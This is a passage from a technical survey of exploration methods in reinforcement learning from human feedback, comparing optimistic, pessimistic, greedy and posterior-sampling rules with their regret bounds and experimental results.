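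The theoretical bounds grow even faster. XPO's bound on loss after T rounds is proportional to e^(2R)/√T, ignoring slower-growing factors. If the reward range R increases by one point, keeping the same guarantee takes about 55 times as many rounds. VPO's regret bound contains exp(2C + C/β), where C limits the size of the reward weights. With C = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 163,000. XPO's bound does not depend exponentially on 1/β, which is its main theoretical advantage when the policy has to move far from the reference.

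Besides periodically updating the opponent (see the discussion of weak comparisons), Chen and colleagues changed the bonus. Their method, SE-POPO, rewards a high predicted probability of beating the opponent's answer instead of a high predicted reward. This bonus can't exceed one, and it depends only on reward differences, so shifting every reward upwards doesn't increase it.

Their key lemma connects win rates to rewards. If an answer is at most one point better than the opponent's, its reward falls short of the best possible reward by at most

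20R · (best answer's win rate − this answer's win rate),

where both win rates are against the same opponent. The factor grows only in proportion to R. The periodic updates keep the opponent close enough for the lemma to apply, and Chen and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed then grows only polynomially with the reward range. Xie and colleagues had described exponential growth as an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model.

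Updating the opponent at every step could instead lead to too little exploration. Xie and colleagues warn that this can happen when both answers are drawn from the current policy and β is small.

### Bonuses that depend on the collected data

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, return to an explicit measure of uncertainty. Their method, DEPO, represents each answer by an embedding and calculates

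b = γ√(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ),

where ψ is the difference between two answers' embeddings and V is the sum of ψψᵀ over past comparisons plus a multiple of the identity matrix. The embeddings come from a frozen copy of the language model, reduced to 512 dimensions. DEPO adds b to the predicted reward gap before converting it into a win rate. Unlike a bonus based only on the reference policy's probabilities, b falls when people have already labelled similar pairs.

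After three rounds with Llama, DEPO's win rate on prompts like those in training was 74.1%, compared with 73.2% for SE-POPO's bonus, 72.9% for XPO and 72.5% for plain DPO. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, DEPO scored 41.6, SE-POPO's bonus 40.1, XPO 38.2 and plain DPO 36.1. The comparisons DEPO collected also covered the embedding space more evenly. In a programming test, DEPO solved 18.8% of medium-difficulty problems, compared with 15.2% for XPO and 14.5% for DPO.

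It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the uncertainty estimate. Zhang and colleagues set γ so that a typical past pair has a b of about 0.02. In the objective they actually optimise, b is a fixed number for each stored pair, so it only changes how strongly that pair's exploration term affects training. For a typical pair, this change is at most about 2%.

The theoretical improvement is also doubtful. If every round's comparisons cover all d directions of the embedding space to at least a degree g, the exploration part of the regret bound is of order √(dT/g) instead of the general d√T. But the differences ψ have length at most one, so g can't exceed 1/d, and √(dT/g) is therefore at least d√T. The special bound improves on the general one by at most logarithmic factors. Both bounds still grow exponentially with the reward scale.

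Too much exploration can be as harmful as too little. DEPO's average reward on general prompts fell from 0.66 to −1.33 when Zhang and colleagues doubled the weight on its exploration term, and to −1.06 when they cut the weight to a tenth of its original value. Li and colleagues found that GEB worked steadily when its bonus was between a millionth and a hundredth of the size of the main loss, and that larger bonuses hurt performance.

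### When fresh labels correct the predictor's errors

An optimistic policy favours overrated behaviour even more than a greedy one does, because the bonus adds to the overestimate. Suppose an answer is worth 0, but the predictor gives it a mean of 1 and a spread of 1. With k = 1, the policy trains as if the answer were worth 2. This is useful if people soon label the answer and the developer refits the predictor, but harmful if training continues for long before then.

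In REC's drone task, adding the disagreement bonus without resetting any ensemble members lowered the average score from 281.0 to 153.9. In a simulated walking task, the same change raised the score from 777.5 to 829.4. The results may differ because the drone received ten new comparisons only every 400,000 steps, compared with every 16,000 for the walker, and so had far longer to exploit each error in the reward predictor. This explanation is tentative because the tasks differ in other ways and each result comes from only three runs, with standard deviations above 170 points for the drone.

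A network in the ensemble that fits the comparisons badly can disagree with the others almost everywhere, and the exploration bonus then rewards uninformative behaviour. Before each refit, Merk and colleagues test every network on the newest comparisons and reset the one that predicts them worst. This makes the bonus depend less on one network's failure to learn from existing labels. The resets raised the drone's score to 382.4.

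RUNE limits the damage from old errors in two ways. After each refit, it recalculates the rewards and bonuses of all stored experience, so the agent doesn't keep learning from a bonus that new labels have removed. It also reduces the bonus over time, which matters once the teacher stops answering, because disagreement can remain with no new comparisons to resolve it.

Correcting more separate errors also takes more labels. In DEPO's formula, a direction with no data has a width of γ if the multiple of the identity matrix is one. If each comparison tests one direction with a difference of length one, reducing that width to a tenth takes 99 comparisons, or about 51,000 for all 512 directions. A developer who collects a few thousand labels per round can correct errors in the directions that the policy explores most, but many other errors will remain.

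In DEPO's experiments, all four methods scored lower on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, after the second round than after the first. Exploration does not seem to explain the drop, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that it can cause short-term losses. Plain DPO, which has no exploration bonus, fell the most, from 32.8 to 30.8, while DEPO fell from 32.8 to 32.2. After the third round, DEPO rose to 32.5 and DPO to 31.2, but XPO fell further, from 31.3 to 31.0.

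New labels can't correct an overestimate that the judges share, as when the camera angle hid broken plates. The spread of the predictions shrinks and the bonus disappears, but the predicted mean stays too high.

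## When the plain reward estimate is enough

In most of the language-model tests above, plain DPO came close to the methods that added an exploration bonus. This may be partly because of the KL penalty that all these methods share. When the KL coefficient β is large compared with the range of rewards, a learner can use the predicted mean reward alone, with no bonus or penalty for uncertainty, and still learn at nearly the fastest possible rate. This guarantee weakens exponentially as β shrinks. It also applies to the KL-regularised objective, which a policy can nearly maximise while earning far less than the highest possible reward.

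### A limit on how rare an answer can become

The closed form of the KL-regularised policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, exp(r/β) lies between 1 and exp(1/β). Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's answers, so it lies in the same range. Dividing the two gives

exp(−1/β) ≤ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ exp(1/β).

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument on this bounded-ratio lemma. The lemma holds for every reward function in the range, including a badly wrong estimate. If β = 1 and the reference policy gives an answer 10% of the time, the trained policy will give it between 3.7% and 27% of the time whatever the predictor's errors, so people will keep labelling it. Without a KL term, a few unlucky labels could make a greedy learner permanently stop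 giving the answer, as in the plate example.

Greedy sampling uses this KL-regularised policy with the predicted mean as r. The policy still samples its answers at random, and is called "greedy" only because it ignores uncertainty in the reward estimate.

### From square-root to logarithmic regret

In this line of work, regret is the total shortfall in the KL-regularised objective over T rounds. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) proved in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* that regret can grow as slowly as log T without any assumption about coverage, whereas earlier bounds for the same setting grew like √T. Between 1,000 and one million rounds, log T doubles while √T grows 32-fold.

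Their algorithm, KL-UCB, still relies on optimism. It adds a bonus to each estimated reward before computing the policy, and its regret is at most of order

(d/β) · log(NT),

where N is the number of candidate reward functions. The eluder dimension d measures how often a new observation can still surprise a learner that has fitted all the earlier ones.

The logarithm arises because small errors in the predicted reward lower the objective roughly in proportion to their square. A policy π scores exactly β · KL(π ‖ π\*) below the optimal policy π\*, as shown in the derivation of the closed form. Suppose two answers are equally good, the reference policy gives each half the time, and β = 1. If the predictor overrates one answer by 0.1, that answer's share rises to 52.5% and the objective falls by 0.0012. If it overrates the answer by 0.2, the share rises to 55% and the objective falls by 0.0050,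 about four times as much.

Without a KL term, an error of size e can switch the policy to an answer up to e worse, so the loss grows in proportion to the error. Reward errors typically shrink like 1/√t after t labels. The sum of 1/√t over T rounds is about 2√T, while the sum of its square, 1/t, is about log T.

### The greedy algorithm and its proof

Wu and colleagues removed the bonus. Each round of their algorithm has four steps:

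1. Draw one answer to a new prompt from the current policy and another from the reference policy.
2. Ask a person which is better.
3. Refit the reward predictor to all the comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
4. Compute the next policy from the predicted mean using the closed form.

The algorithm needs no spread and no confidence bound. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, give a short proof for the simpler case in which people score single answers:

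1. The shortfall in one round is at most 1/β times the predictor's average squared error, where the average is over the answers of a policy that lies between the learned policy and the optimal one.
2. In round t, the predictor's squared error, averaged over the answers that past policies would give, is at most of order log(NT)/t.
3. By the bounded-ratio lemma, no answer's probability can differ between two of these policies by more than a factor of exp(2/β). The average in step 1 is therefore at most exp(2/β) times the average in step 2.
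4. Adding up 1/t over T rounds gives about log T, so the total regret is at most of order (1/β) · exp(2/β) · log T · log(NT).

When the reward predictor is learned from comparisons, the constant they leave undetermined doesn't affect the policy. Only the predictor's errors relative to the reference policy's answers matter, and comparisons with those answers measure exactly these errors. Wang and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for this case. The original bound of Wu and colleagues has the eluder dimension instead of the separate factor log T.

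For a fixed dataset, Wu and colleagues fit the predictor once and use its predicted mean. They prove that the policy comes within ε of the optimum if the number of comparisons is at least

(6/β) · exp(2/β + 1) · C · log(N/δ)/ε,

where C measures how well the data cover pairs of answers from the reference policy, and equals 1 if both answers in each pair come from it. Halving ε doubles the number of comparisons, whereas under the usual 1/ε² rate it would quadruple it. Unlike greedy choice without a KL term, this method needs data only on the reference policy, because no candidate policy can make an answer more than exp(1/β) times as common.

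Both results extend to preferences that no reward function can represent, such as preferring a to b, b to c and c to a. The target is then an equilibrium policy, which no other policy can beat when both are penalized for their distance from the reference policy. The original online bound for this case contains a factor of order exp(9/β)/β³. Wang and colleagues reduce it to exp(3/β)/β, or to exp(1/β)/β in a version that keeps the eluder dimension.

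### The price of leaving out the bonus

KL-UCB's bound has no exponential factor. In its proof, the optimistic estimate is never below the true reward, so the error can be measured on the answers the current policy gives. A greedy estimate can be too low for a good answer. The policy then gives that answer rarely and collects few labels on it, so the greedy proof needs the bounded-ratio lemma to limit how rare the answer can become.

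Wu and colleagues state the extra factor as exp(1/β) in their main theorems, but their proof for Bradley-Terry preferences gives exp(2/β)/β. The last column of the table shows how rare an answer with a 10% probability under the reference policy could become if the predictor wrongly gave it a reward of 0 and every other answer a reward of 1.

| β | exp(1/β) | exp(2/β) | Lowest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
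| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 1 in 25 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 485 million | 1 in 200,000 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1 in 4.4 billion |

With 1,000 candidate reward functions, C = 1 and δ = 0.05, the offline formula requires about 12,000 comparisons to come within 0.1 of the optimum when β = 1, and nearly 8 trillion when β = 0.1. The RLHF experiments described above used KL coefficients from 0.2 down to 0.0001. If rewards span R points instead of one, 1/β in the exponent becomes R/β, so the required number of comparisons rises further.

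The formula probably overstates the difficulty. The second answer in each pair always comes from the reference policy, so an answer that policy gives 10% of the time will keep appearing in about 10% of comparisons, even if the current policy no longer gives it. The serious case is a good answer that the reference policy almost never gives, as in Xie and colleagues' two-answer problem with β = 0.01. Even there, the delay of about 134,000 rounds is far below exp(100), or about 10⁴³.

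In Huang and colleagues' four-answer example with fixed data, KL regularisation alone failed once exp(1/β) reached n², where n is the number of comparisons. Wu and colleagues leave open whether greedy sampling needs an exponential factor in general.

Wang and colleagues show that greedy sampling has the better guarantee when exp(2/β) · log T is smaller than the eluder dimension. With K separate options, the eluder dimension is of order K log T, so, ignoring constants, greedy sampling has the better guarantee when K exceeds exp(2/β). This threshold is about 7 options at β = 1, 55 at β = 0.5 and 485 million at β = 0.1.

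### Simulations with strong and weak regularisation

Wu and colleagues compared greedy sampling with optimism on a small artificial problem with six possible answers and β = 1. For Bradley-Terry preferences, the optimistic versions added 0.3 or 0.5 times a measure of uncertainty. Regret grew at a similar rate under both approaches, but greedy sampling ended with slightly more. Greedy sampling also converged when β was 1/2 and 1/3. Since exp(1/β) is only 20 at β = 1/3, these tests provide little evidence about weak regularisation.

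Wang and colleagues compared greedy sampling with KL-UCB on a problem with three prompts, three answers and five candidate reward functions. They ran both methods for 5,000 rounds with ten random seeds, varying the regularisation strength β from 2 down to 0.0005. Greedy sampling had substantially lower regret when regularisation was strong or moderate. As β shrank, the greedy policy could get stuck on worse answers, and KL-UCB eventually overtook it.

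The two studies disagree about which method is better under strong regularisation, perhaps because their bonuses differed in size. A large bonus makes the policy spend many rounds on answers that it could have ruled out using labels it would have collected anyway.

### Nearly optimal by which measure

The regularised objective penalises distance from the reference policy. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* that an algorithm with logarithmic regret under this objective may not do well under the ordinary one, which counts only reward.

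Suppose a prompt has a common answer with reward 0 and a good answer with reward 1, and the reference policy gives the good answer one time in a million. The table compares the optimal regularised policy with staying at the reference policy and with always giving the good answer.

| β | Good answer's share under the optimal policy | Regularised objective lost by staying at the reference policy | Reward the optimal policy loses compared with always giving the good answer |
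|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003% | 0.0000007 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.002 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 0.31 | 0.002 |

With β = 1, a learner that never finds the good answer has almost no regularised regret, even though it loses nearly all the available reward in every round. Strong regularisation makes the problem easy here because finding the good answer would barely improve the objective. With β = 0.05, the optimal policy nearly always gives the good answer, but the learner has to find it first, and the reference policy produces it only about once in a million comparisons.

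A small β also delays the logarithmic rate. Ji and colleagues prove that with K options, regularised regret grows like √(KT) for about the first K/β² rounds, whatever the algorithm. After that, the best possible regret is of order (K/β) · log T, apart from smaller logarithmic factors, and KL-UCB nearly achieves it. With ten options, the switch to the logarithmic rate comes after about 1,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and 100,000 rounds at β = 0.01.

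The loss grows with the square of the reward error only while the error is smaller than about β. Getting the error that small takes about 1/β² labels per option. In simulations with four options and a million rounds, the worst-case regret without regularisation grew like √T almost throughout. With β between 0.002 and 0.2, its growth gradually slowed, more so for larger β.

### Other divergences

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, extend the logarithmic rate to other penalties for moving away from the reference policy. As in the discussion of exploration bonuses, the penalty is β times the average of f(z) over the reference policy's answers, where z = π/π_ref and f is convex. Their regret bound for an optimistic algorithm contains the largest value of

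1/(z · f″(z)),

which measures how strongly an answer's share responds, in relative terms, to a change in its estimated reward.

For the usual KL penalty, f(z) = z log z and the sensitivity is 1 for every answer. Adding (z − 1)², which gives a mixture of χ² and KL penalties, lowers the sensitivity to 1/(1 + 2z), so reward errors have less effect on answers that the policy has already made common. For forward KL, which averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference policy's answers, the sensitivity is z, which can be very large, so the guarantee is weaker.

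Instead of computing a bonus, a second algorithm in the paper samples answers in proportion to their probability times this sensitivity. It sometimes also draws a pair in which one answer tends to have a high predicted reward and the other a low one. Under the KL penalty, the sensitivity is the same for all answers, so the main part of this sampler is the greedy policy. The answers whose labels matter most are then the ones the policy already gives most often, which helps explain why greedy sampling works under KL.

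Wu and colleagues prove that the sampler's shortfall eventually shrinks like 1/T, but they give no such guarantee for greedy sampling under other divergences. In their simulations with ten answers, the sampler did best and greedy sampling was competitive.

The choice of divergence also affects how rare an underrated answer can become. Under forward KL, an answer's probability can't fall below 1/(1 + 1/β) of its probability under the reference policy, which is 1/21 at β = 0.05. Under the usual KL penalty with the same β, it can fall to about 1/485,000,000 of its reference probability. Adding a χ² penalty limits how common an answer can become, but an underrated answer can still become exponentially rare.

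### Identifying the single best answer

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that greedy methods learn better than even logarithmic regret suggests. To bring regularised regret to zero, a learner has to get the probability of every answer right, but many applications only need the predictor to rank the best answer first. Kang therefore measures the true reward lost by always giving the answer with the highest predicted reward, and calls this temperature-zero regret.

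The analysis assumes that the best answer to every prompt beats the others by at least a fixed margin. If every reward error is smaller than half the margin, the predictor ranks the best answer first, and choosing it incurs no loss. The probability of a larger error falls exponentially as labels accumulate, so the total expected loss stays bounded however long the learner runs. With a fixed dataset from the reference policy, reaching an expected loss of ε takes a number of comparisons proportional to log(1/ε). Reducing the target from 0.01 to 0.0001 then roughly doubles the number needed, whereas under the 1/ε rate it would take a hundred times as many.

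In the online version, both answers in each pair come from the current policy. Kang tested it on an artificial problem like that of Wu and colleagues, with six answers and β equal to 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The loss per round fell almost to zero well before round 100. With fixed datasets of up to 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve fitted the decline in loss better than a curve proportional to 1/n. However, the problem was easy, because the best answer beat the second best by 1.9 points on average, enough for people to prefer it 87% of the time.

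The finite total can also be enormous. If rewards, measured relative to the reference policy's average, never exceed B in size, Kang's online bound for pairwise comparisons contains a factor of exp(8B/β). For B = 1 this is about 3,000 at β = 1 and 10³⁴ at β = 0.1. The offline bound has no such factor, because the reference policy supplies all the data.

The margin is a strong assumption for language models, where the best answer may differ from the next best by a single word. Kang suggests treating it as a restriction to answers that people can reliably tell apart.

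### Whether the predictor can represent the true reward

All these proofs assume realisability, meaning that the true reward is among the candidate reward functions. Under this assumption, the predictor's errors on the answers it sees shrink to zero with enough labels. If no candidate matches the true reward, some error can remain however many labels the learner collects. The policy may then lose a fixed amount in every round, which makes regret grow in proportion to T instead of log T.

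In the three-answer example from the start, an irrelevant feature led the predictor to rank the worst answer, C, highest. If the predictor can't separate that feature from acceptability, new labels on C may only shift the error to other answers. Adding a bonus wouldn't solve this, because KL-UCB's guarantee also assumes realisability, and its confidence bounds can exclude the true reward when that assumption fails. The developer would need a more flexible predictor, or a β large enough to limit how common C can become.

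## Gathering labels with one rule and deploying with another

Greedy sampling relies on the KL penalty to keep good answers from becoming too rare to label. With weaker regularisation, a developer needs some optimism to collect informative labels, but may still want to deploy a pessimistic policy, since people will rely on it. These aims conflict only when one policy has to serve both in the same round. Researchers have separated them by alternating between the rules, training a second policy to explore, or using uncertainty only to choose what to ask the labeller.

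### An exploration budget

Sentenac and colleagues propose an algorithm called OTO (offline-to-online) for a learner that starts with old labels and then acts for T rounds. In each round, OTO makes the optimistic choice if an exploration budget is positive and the pessimistic choice otherwise. The budget keeps the learner's total reward from falling far below what it would get by always making the pessimistic choice.

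The budget depends on a quantity b, the most that the pessimistic choice should lose per round compared with the logging policy, which produced the old labels:

b = (sum of √n(i))/N · √(2 log(K/δ)),

where n(i) is the number of old labels on option i, N is their total and K is the number of options. OTO sets a benchmark γ, equal to the highest lower bound at the start minus αb, where α is a tuning parameter. The budget in round t is

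sum of u(i) · (L(i) − γ) + (L(U) − γ) + (c + T − t) · αb.

L(i) is option i's current lower bound, u(i) is the number of earlier rounds in which OTO explored option i, U is the option that optimism would choose now, and c is the number of pessimistic rounds so far. The sum compares the reward that past exploration has almost certainly earned with the benchmark, and L(U) − γ makes the same comparison for exploring U now. The last term adds an allowance of αb for every pessimistic round, including future ones.

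In the plate example, b is 0.17. With α = 0.2, the allowance is 0.034 per round and the benchmark is 0.50. Method C has a lower bound of 0.294, so trying it risks 0.21, and the robot will try it only if it has at least eight rounds in total. Over 100 rounds, the allowance covers at least 14 exploratory attempts. If C's new attempts average 0.80, its lower bound passes the benchmark after 20 of them, and trying C no longer counts as a risk. If B and C both perform poorly, the robot goes back to A.

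OTO counts the allowances for future rounds in advance, so it tends to explore early, while there is still time to use the results. If the horizon T is unknown, OTO starts with a horizon of two rounds and doubles it each time the learner reaches it, which leads to repeated short bursts of exploration. Setting α to zero gives pure pessimism, and a large α gives something close to pure optimism. Values between 0.1 and 1 worked best in the experiments.

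### Regret over short and long horizons

The next table shows how the worst-case regret of each pure rule grows, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The numbers in brackets are the formulas' values for the plate example, with 441 old labels and horizons of 1, 441 and 44,100 rounds. S is the sum of √n(i), and n_min is the smallest number of labels on any option. In this example, S is 29 and n_min is 16.

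| Rule and comparison | T = 1 | T = N | T much larger than N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism, against the best option | 1/√n_min (0.25) | √(KN) (36) | √(KT) (364) |
| Pessimism, against the best option | 1/√n_min (0.25) | N/√n_min (110) | T/√n_min (11,025) |
| Optimism, against the logging policy | 1/√n_min (0.25) | at most √(KN) (36) | at most √(KT) (364) |
| Pessimism, against the logging policy | at most S/N (0.07) | at most S (29) | at most T·S/N (2,900) |

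For a single round, pessimism and optimism do equally well compared with the best option, but pessimism is much safer compared with the logging policy. Once there are as many new rounds as old labels, optimism is clearly better on the first comparison and nearly as good as pessimism on the second. Over long horizons, optimism has the better guarantee on both.

Pessimism's early advantage also depends on uneven data. If the expert had scored each method 147 times, S/N and 1/√n_min would both be 0.08, and pessimism would have no advantage even in the first round.

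OTO comes close to the better rule on each measure. Its loss against the logging policy is at most (1 + α)b per round when T is known, or 0.21 in the plate example, compared with 0.17 for pure pessimism. Its regret bound against the best option is roughly optimism's bound plus 12K log(K/δ)/(αb). In the plate example, this extra term is about 3,600 points, which a robot that always uses A would take about 18,000 attempts to lose if C is worth 0.80. A larger α reduces the extra term but allows a larger loss against the logging policy.

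Sentenac and colleagues tested the three rules on problems with 20 options. Ten options had 200 old labels each and a true value of 0.5. The other ten had no labels and a true value of 0.25, except in one version where one of them was worth 0.75. Pessimism did better than optimism when no unlabelled option was good. It also did better over 200 rounds when one was good, because that was too little time for optimism to benefit from finding it. Over 2,000 rounds with the good unlabelled option, optimism did better. OTO generally finished between the two, and in this last case it never had to fall back on pessimism.

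They also simulated a company choosing between models for selecting adverts. When one of the new models was better than the existing one, pessimism earned more clicks over 3,000 rounds and optimism earned more over 300,000. OTO came close to the better rule in both cases. Picking the model with the best predictions on held-out data from the existing system did worst. That data contained only adverts the existing model had chosen, so it was a poor guide to how the new models would perform on their own choices.

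### Separate policies for exploring and deploying

*Offline Retraining for Online RL* (2023) uses an optimistic policy to collect data, then trains a pessimistic policy from scratch on all of that data. The paper finds that a policy trained with exploration bonuses can end up performing poorly because the bonuses distort what it learns. The new policy is trained on rewards without bonuses, and it is not biased by the first policy's early training.

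Suppose the plate-stacking robot has made 53 new attempts with C, averaging 0.80. C's upper bound is now 0.915, slightly below B's 0.921, so an optimistic robot would try B next. C's lower bound is 0.60, well above A's 0.535, so a pessimistic robot would use C. If the expert is about to leave, C is the sensible choice, even though optimism was the better way to collect the data.

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, run two policies side by side in RLHF. The main policy maximises the predicted mean reward with the usual KL penalty. A second policy, the enhancer, supplies the other answer in each comparison. Nobody will deploy the enhancer, so its own performance doesn't matter and it can be chosen to make the comparisons informative.

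For a given prompt, let g be the average feature vector of the enhancer's answers minus that of the main policy's answers. The enhancer maximises the total over prompts of

u = c√(gᵀΣ⁻¹g),

where Σ summarises the feature differences in past comparisons and c is a confidence multiplier. This is the uncertainty about which policy's answers are better. The enhancer must also keep β · KL(enhancer ‖ main policy) no larger than u, so it can move far from the main policy only where there is a lot to learn. The best policy satisfies this condition in every round with high probability, so the condition doesn't rule it out. As labels accumulate, u shrinks and the enhancer has to stay closer to the main policy.

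Xiong and colleagues prove that with d features, the number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the best regularised policy is of order d²/(γ²ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here γ is the slope of the sigmoid at the largest possible reward. The guarantee requires no old data, but it covers only one of the main policies from the various rounds and doesn't identify which, so the developer has to find it with a validation set.

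Their experiments don't test the uncertainty rule itself, because it is hard to calculate for a neural network. In the main experiment, the starting policy replaced the enhancer, and a model with 3 billion parameters learned from 25,000 old comparisons and 52,000 new ones collected over three rounds. It reached a gold score of 2.67, compared with 2.15 for DPO on 77,000 old comparisons. Another of their methods reached 2.59 with old comparisons alone, by training a reward model on them to label new answers. Most of the gain over DPO was possible without any new labels from the gold model.

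A larger experiment used best-of-8 sampling to explore, which selects answers with a high predicted reward, whether or not that prediction is uncertain. This sampling also keeps the enhancer close to the main policy, with a KL divergence of at most 1.2.

### Labels on synthesised behaviour

An enhancer's answers are harmless if only the labeller reads them, but a robot that explores can break things. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, avoid this by asking people to label behaviour that never took place. Their method, ReQueST, has three stages:

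1. Train a model of the environment on recordings of past behaviour. It predicts what happens after each action and how likely a sequence of events is.
2. Use this model to synthesise episodes, ask a person to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and refit an ensemble of reward predictors. Repeat until the predictors are good enough.
3. Deploy an agent that plans its actions with the environment model and the ensemble's mean reward.

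Each synthesised episode maximises

usefulness + w · log(probability under the environment model),

where w sets how realistic the episode has to be. ReQueST uses four measures of usefulness in turn: disagreement within the ensemble, high predicted reward, low predicted reward, and difference from earlier episodes. Episodes with high predicted reward expose behaviour that the predictor overrates before any agent carries it out. Episodes with low predicted reward add examples of danger, which ordinary recordings may lack.

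In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. During training it started near the goal and far from the trap, but after deployment it started near the trap. Methods that labelled only the agent's real movements learned nothing about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward predictor recognised every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap.

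Reddy and colleagues designed this task so that real movements would rarely reach the trap, and they used a simulated user to supply the labels. Drawing random positions from across the map also worked, although it took more labels, so much of the advantage came from asking about places the agent hadn't visited. The measures of usefulness mattered more in a car-racing game, where ReQueST clearly outperformed random synthesised episodes.

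The right amount of realism also varied by task. The navigation task needed unrealistic episodes, in which the agent could appear anywhere, while the racing game worked best with fully realistic ones. People may be unable to label images that make no sense.

ReQueST also doesn't remove all the danger, because somebody has to collect the recordings for the environment model. Reddy and colleagues collected them with random actions, which can lead to unsafe situations. They suggest using safe demonstrations and records of past failures instead, or spreading the burden of collection across many tasks by reusing one environment model.

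### Choosing which answers to compare

A language model can explore by writing several answers and sending only the most informative pair to a labeller. The most efficient of the four methods that Asghari and colleagues compared works this way. Their policy is a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and their simulated rater is based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The rater converts its scores for the two answers into a Bradley-Terry probability and uses that probability to choose one at random, so its labels are noisy.

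The reward predictor has one main output and 100 additional ones, all of which share most of the network. Each additional output adds a trained network to a fixed random one, which helps the outputs to disagree about unfamiliar answers. Together they increase the number of parameters by less than 5%. The method processes prompts in batches of 64:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt.
2. For each of the 120 possible pairs, the 100 additional outputs each predict the probability that the rater will prefer one answer to the other.
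3. The rater compares the pair for which these probabilities have the highest variance.
4. The method updates the reward predictor, then trains the policy on its main output, with no bonus or penalty for uncertainty.

The variance of the win probability can differ greatly from the variance of the reward. If half of the outputs put one answer 6 points ahead and the other half put it 10 points ahead, the spread is 2 points, but every output gives a win probability above 99.7%, so a label would add almost no information. If half put the answer 1 point ahead and half put it 1 point behind, the spread is 1 point, but the win probabilities are 73% and 27%, so a label would be much more useful. An upper confidence bound with a fixed k would give the first case twice the bonus of the second.

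The rule can select only from answers that the policy generates. An answer with a 1% probability has a 15% chance of appearing among the 16 sampled answers, and one with a 0.1% probability has a 1.6% chance. A strong uncertainty penalty would make the most uncertain answers even rarer, so training on the main output also helps the selection rule.

With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched the result a fixed policy reached with 200,000, but uncertainty accounts for only part of that advantage. The method also updates the policy after every batch and adds a small positive constant to the training signal to prevent training from collapsing. The online method that sends the rater two random answers out of the 16 does both, so the difference between it and the full method is the best measure of what exploration adds. The full method also has a more complex reward network, but a similar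 change didn't improve the other methods.

The projected 1,000-fold gain comes from fitting a curve to each method's win rate:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−s),

where n is the number of choices and a and s are fitted constants. To match the full method after one million choices, the fixed policy would need a billion, which is 5,000 times as many as the researchers tested. The projection is also sensitive to s. A gain that rises from 10-fold at 20,000 choices to 1,000-fold at one million implies that s is about 2.2 times as large for the full method as for the fixed policy. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain at one million would be about 230-fold.

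### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, uses a single policy that is neither optimistic nor pessimistic. In each round, the learner draws one set of rewards from its posterior distribution and takes the action that would be best if those rewards were true. Its probability of choosing an action therefore equals the probability, given the data, that the action is best.

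Suppose the posteriors in the plate example are normal, with the average scores as means and 0.5/√n as standard deviations. The robot then chooses B 52% of the time, C 35% and A 13%. It tries the uncertain methods often, but it doesn't always choose the least tested one, as an optimistic rule would.

*Bayesian Design Principles for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* proves two bounds on the loss from posterior sampling. The first depends on how much the learner's own actions reveal, and optimism has the same guarantee. The second depends on how much the best policy's actions would still reveal, and pessimism has the same guarantee. Posterior sampling satisfies both. When rewards and transitions are linear in known features, its total regret over T steps is at most proportional to

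√(N/C + T) − √(N/C),

where N is the amount of old data and C is larger when the data cover good policies poorly. If N/C is 10,000, this expression is 0.005 for the first step, compared with 1 for a learner with no old data. After a million steps it is 905, compared with 1,000. Old data therefore protect the learner mainly at the start. Under the same assumptions, an optimistic learner's first step can be very bad however much old data it has, and a pessimistic learner's regret can grow in proportion to T.

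These bounds hold on average over problems drawn from the prior distribution. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) describes the same trade-off for fixed data, where posterior sampling needs no explicit penalty but gives up the worst-case guarantee. OTO's bounds, by contrast, hold in the worst case, against both the best option and the logging policy.

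*Bayesian Design Principles for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* trains neural networks on random resamples of the data to approximate the posterior needed for posterior sampling. On several benchmarks, the resulting agents improved quickly without the sudden drop in performance that optimism can cause. In a simple bandit test, posterior sampling also did better than a rule that gradually switched from pessimism to optimism.

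Once the labels stop, the developer should switch from posterior sampling to the predicted mean, or to a lower bound if mistakes would be serious. In the plate example, the choices made by posterior sampling have an average posterior mean of 0.64, while always choosing B would give 0.66. With posterior sampling, the robot gives up a little reward in each round for information it can no longer collect.

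### When exploration acts on the world

Separating the two rules works best when the only loss from trying an answer is the money spent on labelling it. If a language model writes a bad answer that only a paid labeller sees, the developer loses the price of one comparison, but the same answer could cause harm if the model gave it to a user. With a robot or a medical device, a single exploratory action can do permanent harm, and a limit on average loss, such as OTO's, doesn't prevent this.

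Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, replace optimism with requests to a mentor, which may be a human expert or a policy known to be safe. Their agent holds a probability distribution over models of the world. It takes the most probable models until their total probability reaches a set threshold p, such as 95%, then picks the plan with the highest worst-case value across those models.

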